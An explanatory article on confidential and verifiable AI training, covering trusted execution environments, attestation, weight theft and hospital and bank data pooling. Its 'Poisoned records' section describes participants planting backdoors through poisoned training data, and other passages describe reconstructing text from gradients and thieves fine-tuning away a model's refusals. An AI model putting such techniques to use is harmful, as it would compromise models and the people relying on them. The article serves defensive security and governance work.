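# Confidential and Encrypted Model Training in AI Governance: Model Secrecy, Verifiable Compute and Trust Between Parties

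## Who can read what when a model is trained on someone else's computers

Confidential training is the training of an AI model on computers whose operator cannot read the training data, the model, or both while the training runs. Training a large model takes more processors than most organisations own, so hospitals, companies and even leading AI developers send work to data centres that somebody else runs. Ordinary security practice protects the data and the model in transit and in storage, but the operator can still read them during processing. Regulators, and states that might sign agreements on AI, face a related problem because they want to know what a training run did, but the developer does not want to show them everything in it.

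### The parties

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, names three parties to inference (running a finished model). Training involves the same three parties. The model owner holds the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run or alter it), the architecture and the training code, and wants to keep them secret. The data owner supplies the text, images or records the model learns from. The host owns or operates the computers.

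Training under supervision adds a verifier, such as a regulator, auditor or other state, that wants to check a claim about the run, such as its size or the data used. The chip maker takes no part in the run, but it builds secret keys into its processors, and several of the protections described below depend on those keys. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, therefore counts the chip maker, and anyone in its supply chain who could copy the keys, among the possible attackers.

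One organisation can fill several roles. A developer with its own data centres is both model owner and host. A company that fine-tunes an existing model, by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, may own the result. The host may also distrust the customer. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that a customer's workload may contain malicious code or try to break out of its allotted part of the machine.

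### What a training run holds

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of data, and the software computes a loss, which measures the model's error. It then works backwards through the model to find the gradients, which state for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Finally the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights, combines the gradients with running averages that it keeps from earlier steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a proposal for certifying training runs, write the step as

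*f*(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁),

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimiser's state and d for the batch of data. Everything in this line, including the code that carries out *f*, is something that one party may want to hide from another.

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, from which the run can resume after a fault. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists what a checkpoint contains. For a model with 166.7 billion parameters, it takes up 1,863 GiB, of which a third is weights and two thirds is optimiser state, because the optimiser keeps two averages for every weight. The step counters, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and the data manifest take up only about 0.04 GiB, but a competitor who copied just these would learn how the developer had set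 up the run and what it had listed as training data.

The weights also exist in more than one place. Many runs calculate with a 16-bit copy and keep a more precise 32-bit copy beside it. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance, puts the full training state of such a run at 14 bytes per parameter. In Tao and colleagues' system, checkpoints pass through the ordinary processor's memory from the AI chip to the disk, so protecting only the AI chip would leave them exposed in that memory.

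Gradients carry traces of the training data. In a simple layer of a neural network, the gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and an error signal, so it contains information about those inputs. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) used this structure to reconstruct training text from gradients alone, on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The attacker sees only the average gradient over a batch, yet still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 examples. Large pretraining runs average over far more examples, roughly 1,000 to 8,000 sequences per step in the configurations of Tao and colleagues. The result is therefore most directly relevant to fine-tuning and to joint training by several institutions. The attack matters for designs that hide the data but expose the gradients, since a host that can read memory can read the text directly.

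### Stored, moving and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is on a disk, data in transit is crossing a network, and data in use is in a processor or its memory during a calculation. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body that sets definitions for the field. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) says that data at rest and in transit are now commonly encrypted, and calls data in use the new frontier.

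Ordinary encryption protects training data while it is being uploaded and stored, but not while the host's machines train on it. The data owner encrypts the records and uploads them over an encrypted connection, and the host stores them encrypted. To train on a batch, the software must decrypt it into a server's main memory and copy it to the AI chips. The chips multiply the data by the weights, exchange the resulting gradients over fast links and update the weights. The software later saves a checkpoint to disk, where it may encrypt it again. From decryption until that point, the data, gradients and weights are all unencrypted, because multiplying two numbers scrambled by ordinary encryption gives a meaningless result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same constraint for inference, where the calculation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights.

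*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists who or what can use that access: the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several customers), the host's operating system, another tenant with enough privileges, and anyone who can physically touch the machine. ANSSI states that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. *Confidential computing*, from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that unauthorised people may also modify the exposed data, which during training would change what the model learns.

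### The tools, in brief

Confidential training can try to close this gap in two ways, the first of which relies on special chips. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software. Attestation is a report of which hardware and software are running, signed with a key built into the chip. The industry term "confidential computing" covers only this route, because the Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as protecting data in use inside a hardware-based, attested TEE. Under the Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a server that encrypts its memory without attestation does not meet the definition, because nobody outside can tell whether the host has switched the protection off. With attestation, the data owner can withhold the decryption key until the report has been verified.

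RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses "attestation" in a looser sense, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which a chip's signed report does not cover.

Anyone who relies on a TEE must still trust its trusted computing base, which is everything that must work as promised for the guarantee to hold. A TEE is designed to shrink this base to the chip and the software inside the protected region, leaving out the host's operating system and hypervisor.

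The other way is cryptographic and needs no special chip. Homomorphic encryption lets the host compute on encrypted data and return a result it cannot read. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute jointly on data split so that none of them can read it. Both are much slower than ordinary computation. TEEs have the widest reach of these tools. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) sorts the technologies into those that protect input data and those that protect shared models, and lists only TEEs in both groups.

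Other tools are used to prove things. A hash is a short string computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The owner publishes a short string and can later show that the data has not changed. A Merkle tree hashes the items of a collection in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the owner to the whole collection, yet checking one record out of a million takes only about twenty hashes. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

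The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines all four. For each run, the trainer publishes a commitment to the dataset, hashes that identify the starting model and the declared terms of the run, and a zero-knowledge proof tied to the final model. Merkle paths let outsiders check individual items in the parts of the run open to them.

### Neighbouring ideas

Access control limits which of the host's staff may read a customer's data, but even when it is strict, the host still decides who gets access. Some cloud companies sell "confidential services" that they run themselves, supposedly inside protected hardware. ANSSI advises customers to treat these services with the same caution as the ordinary versions, because the provider keeps full control and the customer can never meaningfully attest them.

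A contractual promise gives the customer a claim against the host after a breach, if the customer finds out. Amazon promises in the terms of its Nitro cloud system that its operators have no access to customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that outsiders have difficulty verifying such controls, though a third party did examine Amazon's. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a chatbot operator could in principle secretly sell users' names and medical conditions to insurers, whatever its privacy policy promised.

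Output privacy concerns what the finished model reveals. If a clinic trains a model on its patients' records in perfect secrecy and then opens it to the public, users may be able to extract passages from the records or establish that a certain person was in the training data, which is known as membership inference. If the clinic treats addiction, revealing that someone was a patient is damaging in itself. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* (2025) describes a similar case in which an organisation fine-tunes a model on documents that contain customers' personal details. The organisation removes the details before training and restricts queries afterwards, two protections that encrypting the training run would not have provided.

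People most often confuse confidential training with verifiable training, which leaves evidence that others can use to check what the run did. Allen and colleagues express the underlying property, computational integrity, as Output = Program(Input), meaning that the result came from the stated program and data. A run can be confidential or verifiable without being both. If a data owner sends records under homomorphic encryption, the host learns nothing from them, but the Confidential Computing Consortium notes that such encryption cannot by itself ensure that the host performed the right operations. The host might, for example, skip half the steps. By contrast, Liu and Sharma have built a leaderboard for research models whose developers may disclose data, code and weights. Its certificate shows whether a given piece of text went into the training, which is useful even when nothing is secret.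 *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* aims for both confidentiality and verifiability, with a private mode that hides the choice of training examples while keeping the proof checkable.

Allen and colleagues observe that an encrypted channel is worthless if the program receiving the data forwards everything to an insurance company. In practice, then, keeping data secret requires some proof, at least of which program will receive it. This is why the definition of confidential computing includes attestation.

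### Four cases

Who needs protection from whom depends on the arrangement. The table lists four arrangements and the access the parties would want in each if they trusted one another as little as possible.

| Case | Who may read the data | Who may read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital fine-tunes an open model in a commercial cloud | The hospital | Original weights: anyone. Fine-tuned weights: the hospital |
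| A customer fine-tunes a developer's proprietary model | The customer | Original weights: the developer. Fine-tuned weights: the developer at most |
| A developer trains a model on a rival's cluster | The developer | The developer |
| A state trains a model under an AI agreement | The state and its developer | The state and its developer |

The hospital's case is the simplest because the starting model contains nothing secret. The cloud company should not see the patient records or the fine-tuned weights, which may contain passages from those records.

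When a customer fine-tunes a proprietary model, the customer must not obtain the weights and the developer must not obtain the data, even if the developer is also the host. The fine-tuned weights contain both the developer's property and traces of the customer's records, so a cautious customer would want them sealed from the developer as well. The customer also cannot watch the work it pays for. *ReplayAudit* (2026) compares ways to check fine-tuning done by an outside provider. Its own method repeats selected stretches of the run, which requires the provider to reveal the saved states and batches from those stretches. A customer who did the checking itself would therefore see the proprietary weights. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this disclosure, but they verify only the calculations encoded in them.

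AI developers already rent computers from rivals. In May 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, leased its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, to Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*. By late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026). The lease is an imperfect example of the third case because Anthropic uses the cluster to serve its models, not to train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Serving models there still means loading their weights onto a competitor's machines, and training there would add the data, the code and the optimiser state.

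In the fourth case, the host may be a domestic data centre that the developer trusts, and the outsider is another state acting as verifier. The verifier is not allowed to read the data or the weights, but it wants evidence that the training run complied with the agreement. There is a small precedent in the testing of finished models. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a trial in which the UK's AI Security Institute hosted a test dataset and Anthropic supplied an open model as a stand-in for its own. The evaluation ran inside protected NVIDIA H100 chips, which kept both the data and the model private. To verify an agreement on training, a state would also need completeness, the assurance that the developer's state has declared all relevant computation. A proof about one declared run cannot rule out a second, undeclared run in another building.

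## Why data owners want training the host cannot read

Without confidential training, a hospital that lacks processors must either expose its patients' records to a host or do without the model. The data owner's argument has four steps:

1. An owner cannot lawfully or safely show some useful data to a host.
2. A contract can forbid misuse, but it does not let the owner check what the host does.
3. Training needs the data in readable form somewhere.
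4. A technical barrier between the host and the data therefore allows training that would otherwise not happen.

The case for training that the host cannot read is strongest when several organisations want to pool their records. It is weaker when one owner rents computing power from one host, because the law often allows that already, and weaker still when the owner can find a substitute for the sensitive data.

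### Which data an owner must withhold

Pooling records can improve a model. *Exploring the limits of localization* used 43,926 cases from 23 hospitals to compare models that predict kidney injury after heart surgery. Models trained on data from many hospitals outperformed those trained at a single hospital, and the hospitals with the fewest cases gained most.

The law often allows a host to see personal data that confidential training would hide from it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital is normally a controller and may hire a cloud company as its processor, provided there is a suitable contract and adequate security.

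Sharing data between organisations is harder. *Privacy-Preserving Prediction of Postoperative Mortality in Multi-Institutional Data* describes regulations that keep patient-level records inside each hospital, and Google Cloud reports that privacy concerns often restrict what data banks can share to detect fraud together. Some owners also set stricter rules than the general law. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) reports that certain workloads at CSCS, a Swiss supercomputing centre, require that the centre have no access to the data on disk or in transit. The institution that owns the data holds the keys and uses the arrangement to run finished models on sensitive data.

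For company know-how, the obstacle is commercial. A manufacturer is free to upload its design files to any provider, but the provider could add them to its own training data, and competitors could then benefit from the provider's next model. The manufacturer would struggle to prove that the model had learned a technique from its files. Many companies accept the risk. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models by submitting their data to OpenAI's service. That figure does not show how much data companies hold back.

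### What a contract leaves unchecked

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the joint board of the EU's data-protection authorities, treat contractual bans on re-identifying people as a complement to technical measures, because the parties may revise or disregard a contract. A host's promise not to look at the data has the same weakness.

*Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026), by Sweden's data-protection authority IMY, examines a plan by the truck maker Volvo to process camera footage in TEEs on a mobile network operator's computers. IMY contrasts the technical evidence from attestation with ordinary cloud services, where customers rely largely on contracts and assurances. It also warns that providers of commercial TEE services often run the attestation service themselves, so customers still have to take the provider's word. Volvo planned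 to control both the attestation and the keys.

An owner can also negotiate a right to audit the host. But an audit shows the system as it was when the auditor examined it, whereas attestation can be done before every data transfer. The claim about contracts therefore holds as long as the owner, or someone independent of the host, does the checking.

### Where the readable copy has to be

Training on ordinary chips needs readable data, but the readable copy can stay with its owner. In federated learning, each organisation trains on its own machines and sends only model updates to a central server, the aggregator. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* tested this with records from two centres. The federated models performed about as well as centrally trained models and better than local ones. Homomorphic encryption would let a host train without holding a readable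 copy, though far more slowly.

A group of well-equipped hospitals therefore doesn't need to send records to a host. Protected hardware still matters because some hospitals lack the processors to train locally, and because model updates can leak traces of the records. Li and Li, for example, reconstructed training text from gradients.

### Pooled brain scans and bank transfers

The best-known medical project dealt with that leak by using TEEs to protect the steps that combined the updates. The University of Pennsylvania and other teaching hospitals used federated learning to train a model to find brain tumours. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) reports that detection of cancerous tumours improved by 33%. The TEEs used Intel's SGX, and raw patient data stayed on each hospital's own computers, according to Digiworld's *Intel and Penn Medicine publish results of largest medical federated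 learning study*.

According to Intel, the comparison was with models trained on the largest public data set of the time. The 33% therefore measures the value of more data, not the contribution of the TEEs. The TEEs matter to the result only if some hospitals would not have taken part without them. The Consortium says that the hospitals needed the protection, but it exists to promote the technology.

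Allen and colleagues propose a simpler design, in which the hospitals send their raw records over encrypted channels into one TEE and only the trained model comes out. This avoids federated learning's extra computation and possible loss of accuracy. The model can come with an attestation of who contributed data and how the training went. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, object that central training requires a great deal of trust in a TEE on remote and possibly hostile premises. They would keep the records at each hospital and put both the local training and the aggregator inside TEEs. An attacker who broke into the aggregator would then find model updates instead of everyone's records. Their design suits hospitals that own the necessary machines, but a hospital that has to rent them would rely on a host's TEE under either design.

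Banks have also tested pooled training, but on artificial transactions, so no bank had to trust the system with its customers' records. Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, ran a year of experiments with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, and announced the results in September 2025, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025). The participants used federated learning to train a shared model on ten million artificial transactions. Finextra's *Swift and top banks test use of AI and data sharing* reports that the model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift plans to use real transactions in the next phase, according to TechIntelPro's *Swift AI trials double fraud detection through cross-border collaboration*. That will be a better test of whether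 banks' lawyers accept the barrier.

### Classified and hazardous data

Governments hold data that could improve safety classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous conversations with a chatbot. A classifier for nuclear weapons questions would ideally learn from what weapons experts know, but much of that knowledge is secret.

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built such a classifier without confidential training. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts generated from the agency's examples, so the test exposed neither the agency's secrets nor users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

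This is a counterexample to the claim that the work would otherwise not happen. But the artificial conversations used instead were less varied than real ones, and the deployed classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A TEE that neither party could read might have allowed a test on real conversations, similar to the trial in which the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic evaluated a model inside protected chips.

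The Pentagon is considering a different solution. According to The Decoder, it plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, after first testing how well models do with unclassified data. The training would take place on copies of the companies' models in a data centre approved for classified work, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. A government that controls the building and vets the people in it has less need for training the host cannot read than one that must rent computers from a foreign company.

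### What data-protection authorities accept

Data hidden from the host are still subject to the GDPR. Under the EDPB draft, whether data are personal for anyone processing them on a controller's behalf depends on the controller's perspective. A hospital can identify its patients, so their records are also personal data for a cloud company processing them on the hospital's instructions, even if the company sees only scrambled text. The draft was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

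It is less settled whether a host that cannot read the data counts as a processor, with a processor's legal duties. IMY expects that most providers of commercial TEE services are processors, but it found several facts that weighed against this in Volvo's case. Volvo controlled the attestation and the keys, and the operator had no technical means of reaching the footage, even for support work. IMY also gave weight to the fact that the environments are temporary and leave no personal data behind to return or delete. It contrasted them with hosting services, which normally count as processors even when the stored data is encrypted. This reasoning fits a training run less well, because a run can last for weeks and usually saves checkpoints to the host's disks. Volvo's service was also not yet in operation when IMY reported.

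Authorities accept TEEs as a safeguard. The EDPS says confidential computing contributes to data protection by design and can make it easier to comply with the rules on data transfers when the cloud is in a country whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. The EDPB's guidelines on scientific research list secure processing environments and privacy-enhancing technologies among the possible safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

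With this safeguard, the hospital still needs a legal basis for training on the records. IMY adds that a TEE alone does not guarantee compliance, because faulty application code or a wrong setting can undo the protection.

### When customer and provider both have secrets

Fine-tuning a proprietary model is harder because the provider must also hide its weights from the customer. In principle, one TEE could hold both the model's weights and the customer's data, with each side releasing its own key after checking the attestation. But each side also has to know that the code inside will not pass its secret to the other. The customer would like to read the training code, which the provider may also want to keep secret. An independent examiner could inspect the code and publish its hash, which both sides could look for in the attestation report. The fine-tuned model would have to stay in protected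 hardware while it answers queries, because its weights contain both sides' secrets.

Companies have demonstrated parts of this. In June 2021 the platform BeeKeeperAI sent algorithms into protected environments at two holders of health data, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating healthcare AI innovation with Zero Trust technology*, a vendor's account. Training large language models this way is harder. In Jin and colleagues' system, the customer supplies the data, never sees the weights, and can check afterwards that the provider did the agreed work. But the fine-tuning runs on the provider's ordinary chips, where the provider can read the data. Jin and colleagues chose this design because they judged it impractical to fit the training of a large model into a TEE.

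*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that confidential computing efforts focus mainly on inference, and lists confidential fine-tuning as a project researchers could still develop. Until confidential fine-tuning is in regular use, most customers of proprietary models will depend on the provider's contract to protect their data.

### What the finished model can give away

Hiding training data from the host does not stop the finished model from repeating it. Training rewards the model for predicting the next word of each text, and the model can do this for a rare text, such as an unusual patient's history, by memorising it. The Pentagon's plan carries this risk even in an approved data centre. According to daily.dev's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, a trained model might reveal an operative's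 identity to military users who lack the clearance to know it.

Output controls are one remedy. The owner can restrict who may query the model, limit the number of queries and filter out answers that match training records. The filter can miss paraphrases, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

Differential privacy works during training instead. It limits how much any one record can affect the result. A randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible trained models,

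Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, including a patient's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without it. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, a very weak guarantee. To meet the condition, the training software usually caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients at every step. The noise lowers accuracy, and the loss tends to be largest for rare cases because they have few training examples.

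In ordinary federated learning, each hospital can add its own noise before sending an update, as Guo and colleagues describe. Software inside a TEE can instead add noise once, to the combined update, which reduces the total noise and allows a more accurate result. In their design, attestation covers the code and settings of the whole job, so each hospital could confirm that the noise step is included.

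Differential privacy protects single records, which limits its use for company know-how. If 500 of a manufacturer's documents describe the same process, removing one changes little, and a differentially private model can still learn the process. The manufacturer fine-tunes the model so that it will learn the process, so it has to protect that knowledge by controlling who can use the model and who holds the weights.

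### Poisoned records

Pooling data that nobody else can see also makes sabotage easier. A participant can add false examples or change labels to bias the model or plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If the hospitals could read one another's records, a doctor might notice scans with the wrong diagnosis. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that training on unshared data is hard to audit.

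In their remedy, each participant commits to its dataset before training by computing a Merkle tree over it and publishing the root combined with a random number. The TEE then checks every block of data it reads against the tree. A saboteur can no longer adjust poisoned data in response to the intermediate models, and so must design an attack that works whatever the others contribute. Participants can also agree on a data-cleaning step, which the TEE enforces.

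Neither measure stops a participant from committing to bad data, and a cleaning step catches only the kinds of error its designers expected. If the finished model misbehaves, an auditor can use the attestation reports and commitments to establish which datasets went into it, but would still need permission to read the records to find the poisoned examples.

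## Why model developers want weights the host cannot read

Developers that rent computers want to hide their models from the host, especially the weights, much as a hospital would want to hide its records. They argue that weights should be readable only inside attested hardware, because thieves can easily run and alter stolen weights without the safeguards, a host or its staff can read ordinary memory, and developers increasingly use other firms' machines. This conclusion does not necessarily follow, since a developer could also build its own data centres or guard a rented one closely. Restricting access to weights in this way is also easier for a finished model than for one still in training.

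### What a thief gains

Copying a model costs far less than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). To use stolen weights, a thief would need computers to run the model and would need to know its architecture, which RAND thinks might be inferred from the structure of the weights.

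The thief would also escape the developer's safeguards. Some run outside the model, on servers that screen requests and suspend abusive accounts, so the stolen file does not include them. Others are refusals the model learned in training, which fine-tuning can remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves do not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely.

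There is little public evidence of weight theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Mistral and Meta. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case of weight theft, by a host or anyone else, as of December 2025. The case for guarding against hosts therefore rests on what they could do. But a theft by a host might never be discovered, because copying memory leaves the original in place.

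### A rival as landlord

The largest developers are renting more computing capacity, which exposes their weights to outside hosts. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, and $30 billion of capacity in Microsoft's cloud. After Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spreading a model across many sites raises the risk of theft because a thief needs only one copy. elsiejang1 writes in the explainer *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre where they run.

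Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's Colossus 1 is the clearest example of a rival acting as host. Three months before the deal, SpaceX head Elon Musk accused Anthropic's AI of bias and wrote that the company would inevitably end up "misanthropic", according to CNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that by October the companies' agreements allowed for up to $120.5 billion in spending, with terms running into 2029.

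Anthropic reportedly uses Colossus 1 to run models, not to train them. SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its own Grok models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of ageing network equipment, mixed generations of chips and delays in the links to two campuses more than ten miles away. Such faults do the most harm in training, where all the chips have to exchange gradients at every step. When a model is only being run, small groups of chips can answer users' requests on their own.

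The agreements now also give Anthropic capacity at Colossus II, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. CNA reports that SpaceX had moved its own training there. Claude's weights may therefore sit in the same complex where a competitor trains its models.

SpaceX has a strong reason not to steal the weights. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that one customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. A proven theft would put that income at risk. But this incentive does little to restrain a disgruntled technician or a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the host's network. A technical barrier is therefore easier to justify as protection against the host's staff and intruders than against its management.

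### Data centres abroad

American policy is likely to put more model weights in countries where local staff are a security concern. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allied countries, and Executive Order 14320 implements this. Each package covers hardware, cloud services, data pipelines, models and applications, and must include measures to secure the models.

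Under the plan elsiejang1 describes, American cloud firms would operate chips and data centres in partner countries. The host would be an American company, but some of its employees would live under another government, which might compel them to help its intelligence services. A contract with the company offers little protection against such an order. If the weights were readable only inside the chip, an employee who obeyed the order would have much less to hand over.

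The programme calls for security measures but gives no specific guidance on how to implement them in hardware. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards, last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped the first AI chip that supported it. elsiejang1 urged the Department of Commerce to consider such hardware when evaluating export packages.

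Location also matters. Anthropic says it adds capacity in democratic countries where the supply chain and facilities will be secure. The expansion it describes in Asia and Europe is for inference, so the weights at risk there also belong to finished models.

### Why a training cluster exposes more

A thief who copied the latest checkpoint from a training cluster could continue the run, whereas a serving cluster holds only the weights and the software that runs them. Earlier checkpoints can also be valuable because some predate refusal training, so a thief would not have to remove the model's refusals.

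The code and settings also reveal methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), treats these methods, which include architectures, training algorithms and ways of cleaning data, as a separate target for theft. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards, while stolen weights provide a single model that is ready to use.

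Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can profit from a method only with enough chips, data and engineers. Many criminals lack these, but a rival AI developer acting as host has all of them. A developer that trained on a competitor's cluster would therefore expose its methods to one of the few parties able to use them.

Methods are also harder to contain than weights because they are smaller. One of RAND's measures for protecting weights is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold them, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate a thief would need centuries to remove a terabyte of weights, but only fifteen minutes to remove a 100-kilobyte training script.

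Engineers also need closer access to a model during training than during serving, when the protected software can simply accept and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests a narrow interface through which trusted researchers send inputs and gradients without reading the weights, but it notes that popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings require full access. TEEs disable features such as breakpoints and execution traces, which engineers use to find faults in a run.

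*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes that all training, fine-tuning and research on the weights take place in "Weight Enclaves", networks cut off from the outside and each confined to a single facility. Enclaves at different sites could not connect directly, and large transfers between them would travel on encrypted disks. This rules out training one model across several campuses in the ordinary way, and the standard lists geographically distributed training as a key open question.

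### What RAND asks of confidential computing

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Confidential computing first appears at the fourth.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies, which staff reach through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing when available |
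| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The SL4 measures, a completely isolated network and formal verification of key hardware |

At SL4, the protection must meet three conditions. First, the TEE must resist physical attacks, which RAND said AI chips did not do in 2024. Second, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stored only there. Third, the TEE may run only signed, audited code. This code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response.

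The last condition describes serving. Training code has to change the weights at every step and save them periodically, so the condition, read literally, would forbid training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic restate it more broadly, allowing the code to use the weights directly only as far as the AI workload requires. An auditor would find this harder to check for training than for serving, because training code is more complicated and changes more often.

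RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. They disagreed widely about how much security the upper levels need. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4, which requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. Leasing a whole data centre would help meet this requirement, but the developer would still need to keep the host out of the memory.

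Each level describes the security needed to stop a given attacker. RAND does not say which models need which level, so a developer has to decide whether its model is dangerous enough to justify SL4.

### What the developers have promised

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both endorsed the technology in May 2024, in statements that elsiejang1 quotes. OpenAI put it first in a list of security measures for advanced AI and called for trusted computing to extend "beyond the CPU host and into AI accelerators themselves". The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included TPUs, Google's own AI chips, "with confidential compute capabilities" in its highest security level. At that level, people would generally be unable to access the weights, even if several acted together. A Google representative said in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet have these capabilities.

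More recent descriptions leave developers considerable freedom. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, says Google DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. It cites OpenAI's call to extend trusted computing, which is weaker than a commitment to use it. It also says frontier safety policies require enhanced controls, "possibly including" confidential computing, for models at ASL-4 (a high level on Anthropic's risk scale) and above. That wording would let a developer rely on other controls instead.

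### Two designs for sealed weights

The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic shows how a developer could run a model on a host it does not trust. As elsiejang1 explains, the design assumes that attackers fully control the host's machines. The developer delivers encrypted weights, and only attested software can obtain the key. The developer must also be able to trace where the weights go inside that software, to ensure the software does not log or copy them.

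Because AI chips are separate from the ordinary processor, the protected region has to include either both or the AI chip alone. In the simplest version, the AI chip decrypts the weights and the processor only passes on data it cannot read. Alternatively, the processor has its own trusted execution environment (TEE), which decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the chip. If the AI chip has no protection, the designers would attach it to the processor's TEE. This fallback remains open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

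The paper does not cover training or the security of the links between AI chips, which large training runs depend on. But it suggests that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate the weights from the start of pretraining, so that even its own staff never have direct access to them. The paper also warns that insecure backups can defeat the protection. Checkpoints saved during training are backups, so each one would need the same protection as the live weights.

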